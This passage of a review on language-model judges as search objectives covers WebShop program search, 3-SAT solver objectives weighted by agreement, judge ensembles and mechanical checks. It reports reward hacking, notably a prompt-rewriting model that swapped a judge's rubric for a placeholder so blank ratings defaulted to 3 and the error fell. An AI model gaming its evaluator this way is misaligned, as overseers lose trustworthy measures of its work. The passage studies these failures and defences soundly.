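The evolved judge also had a weakness that stronger selection could exploit. It was more accurate than the fixed rubric overall, but it overrated total failures. In two sets of purchases that had earned nothing, it predicted average rewards of 0.40 and 0.30, while the fixed rubric predicted 0.15 in both. The searches compared about 40 programs, and each program's score was averaged over 500 tasks, so a few overrated failures were unlikely to decide the winner. In all five searches that began from an untrained program, the program the judge scored highest was the best one generated.

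Most of the evolved judge's benefit came before that final choice, because its scores and comments led the search to better programs. Picking the truly best program from each fixed-rubric search would have raised the average reward on the tasks used for the search only from 0.697 to 0.705, while the evolved judge's searches reached 0.780. In contrast, Toledo and colleagues found that two of their Kaggle agents lost reward almost entirely through the final choice. A check on the winners would therefore have recovered most of the loss for those agents, but very little in WebShop.

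### Weighting objectives by agreement

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for faster 3-SAT solvers that work on large problems. Testing every candidate on large problems takes a lot of computation, so the score has to rely partly on smaller ones. Their system used 42 formulas, or objectives, rather than one to turn a solver's measured results into scores. A person wrote one formula and a language model wrote the rest. The scores are proxies rather than a model's opinions, although a model decided what 41 of them should reward.

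Each objective ranks all the solvers. The system then compares the objectives two at a time using Kendall's τ, the share of solver pairs that the two objectives put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. An objective's weight is proportional to its median τ with the others, or zero if that median is negative. The following invented example has four solvers, A to D.

| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median τ with the others | Weight |
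|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | 0.33 | 25% |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 25% |
| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0% |

Objectives 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs, so their τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. The consensus is the weighted average of the ranks, which puts solver A first at 1.25, followed by B at 1.75, C at 3.25 and D at 3.75. The real system also multiplies an objective's weight by 0.9 for each round since the objective was created, and a language model called the meta-agent can raise or lower the weights after reading the results.

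Now suppose the first three objectives cover only small problems, and only objective 4 covers large problems, where D really is best. The arithmetic is the same, so A still wins and the one useful objective has no weight.

In the actual search, the consensus corrected a clear mistake. The person's formula fitted a curve to each solver's results and predicted how much computation the solver would need on problems with 2,000 variables. It ranked design 247 second of 414 because that design's results lay almost perfectly on a favourable curve, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. Design 340, which had solved problems with 1,810 variables, came sixth. The consensus ranked design 247 only 172nd, because many of the other objectives rewarded solvers for large problems they had actually solved.

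That is evidence of a better ranking, but the consensus did not clearly lead to a better search. Zhang and colleagues ran more searches with different scores and recorded the largest problem size, in variables, at which the best solver finished more than half of 100 problems within its budget. The starting solver reached 453 variables.

| Score used in the search | New designs | Largest size solved |
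|---|---|---|
| The person's formula, first run | 166 | 2,560 |
| The person's formula, second run | 166 | 640 |
| Consensus | 166 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 166 | 905 |
| One formula written by a model | 62 | 905 |
| Share of 320-variable problems solved | 62 | 453 |

The person's formula produced both the best and the worst of the four long runs. Its best solver was the fastest in the study on new problems with 1,810 variables, taking a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for design 340 and 3.1 million for a tuned version of the original solver. The formula's tendency to favor untested designs may partly correct itself during a search, because designs with high scores are tested on larger problems.

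Each score comes from only one or two runs, so luck could explain most of these differences. *Evolution or Illusion?* shows that single runs can mislead, since on one of its tasks the search method that came last with one run came first with forty.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can reinforce a shared error. A group of 23 closely related objectives held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. The system's goal was to solve hard, large 3-SAT problems in general, but all 42 objectives used test problems from one family, built around a hidden solution, and no weighting could correct for that. On 640-variable problems from outside that family, design 340 needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned original needed 71,000, though design 340 was faster on an easier outside set.

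### Averaging several judges

The simplest defence is to average several judges, in the hope that an exploit that fools one won't fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this can help. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. In the earlier example of picking from 1,000 candidates with a noisy judge, four independent ratings raised the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 2.9. Four judges worth 1.5 would raise it only to 2.5. The true figure may be better than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's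 own mistakes look like errors the four have in common.

They also tested averaging in a real selection task. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges' scores determined which answer was selected for each problem. Because a computer can check the answers, success could be measured without a judge. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems. The single judge that had looked best on other problems selected a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, and the average of five judges did so for 10%. The average beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

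Averaging therefore helped, but it left most of the available correct answers unchosen. The plain average did at least as well as more elaborate rules, such as using the lowest of the five scores, penalising disagreement or giving less weight to judges with similar errors. The generator got only 3% of its answers right, so the gains might differ with a stronger one.

Averaging reduced the inflation in the winner's score more clearly than it improved the choice of winner, so a less inflated score does not necessarily mean a better search.

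Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If five judges each give a paper an 8, the paper may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may have overrated it by three points. Disagreement between judges is also a poor warning sign, since errors that differ between judges tend to cancel out while shared ones don't. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measurement of a different kind, such as an exact check, because another language model may make the same error.

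*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether an exploit that works on one judge also works on the others, since repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose blind spots the judges share. Yang and colleagues had in effect run such a test on paper reviews, where about 60% of the gain from optimising for one AI reviewer carried over to a different one.

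### Choosing and changing the judge

Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, used FunSearch to invent recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. A language model scored each recipe and its accompanying story using a rubric based on the contest's, and four models later rated the winning recipes for creativity. They conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the length of the search.

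More search had little effect on creativity. The average rating was 3.92 out of 5 after five rounds, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30. Winners averaged 4.71 on the selection rubric with repeated search and 4.00 with a single round, but their final creativity ratings, which were what the researchers cared about, were almost the same. The rubric also covers taste, appearance and family traditions, so the recipes may have improved in ways the creativity ratings didn't measure.

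In a second experiment, recipes selected by a judge with 8 billion parameters were rated 0.16 points higher for creativity than those selected by a judge with 17 billion. The larger judge was also one of the four final raters, but that should have favoured its own selections, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse. However, the judge's size and the generator's randomness together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and no person rated or tasted the recipes. The study shows that the choice of judge can change the outcome, but it gives little reason to prefer small judges in general.

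None of these recipe searches switched judges partway through. Switching should remove gains that depend on one judge's quirks, but not those that carry over to other judges. Switching also makes old and new scores hard to compare, so the search has to rescore its archive. The consensus system avoids this problem by reranking all its solvers each time it adds an objective.

*PromptOps* (2026) examines the related problem of when to rewrite a judge's prompt as the material it judges changes. Frequent rewriting restored accuracy sooner but cost more, and adding more stages of prompt optimisation did not reliably help. The experiment used one benchmark and three repetitions per condition, and it didn't select candidates by the judge's scores. To learn whether switching judges protects a search, researchers would need to run the same search with one judge and with several in turn, then have people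 grade both sets of winners without knowing which search produced them.

### Checks that can overrule the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems, mostly for contract review, in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to raise a score. One system was meant to bring a code-quality judge's ratings closer to reference scores from 1 to 5. The rewriting model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder.

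Improving the rubric did not solve such problems. Over six rounds of rewriting, the judge's agreement with the reference scores levelled off, and the only reliable gain came from a rule about the order in which the judge wrote its output. Wahi's later system therefore rejects any change that fails mechanical checks, even if the model judge approves it. A change also must not lower the measured pass rate. Some of the tests are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

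Wahi's field report has no comparison group, so it can't show how much each measure helped. For free-form contract edits, the pass rate itself comes from a model judge. Wahi also acknowledges that the rewriting model retains the judge's objections across up to three attempts, so it can learn to satisfy the judge without improving the result. Pan and colleagues had found that a shared history similarly inflated the scores of student essays.

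In a controlled comparison, Teng and colleagues ran WebShop searches with and without a check that let a program advance only if its true reward on 50 clothing tasks stayed at about the starting level or higher. Searches that began from a clothing-trained program averaged 0.703 on the new kind of goods with the check and 0.695 without it, and their results varied much less from run to run with the check. Searches that began from an untrained program averaged 0.710 with the check and 0.780 without it. The starting level was presumably low in that case, so the check probably rejected few programs. This, like the disappointing repeat series, suggests that the 0.780 was partly luck. The check also measured skill at buying clothes, which the search was no longer trying to improve.

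Checking candidates against the real goal can be more useful, and a search doesn't have to check every candidate. It can check only those whose scores would make them the new leader, as in the audit by Oved and colleagues. Among n independent candidates, the expected number of new leaders is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 6 for 200 candidates and 7.5 for 1,000. An evolutionary search that keeps improving may need more checks, and a candidate that exploits the score but ranks just below the leader can still become a parent without being checked.

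Re-running a program six times takes little work. But people needed 103 hours per idea in the study by Si and colleagues, and at that rate, checking the leaders of a 1,000-idea search would take about 770 hours of skilled work.
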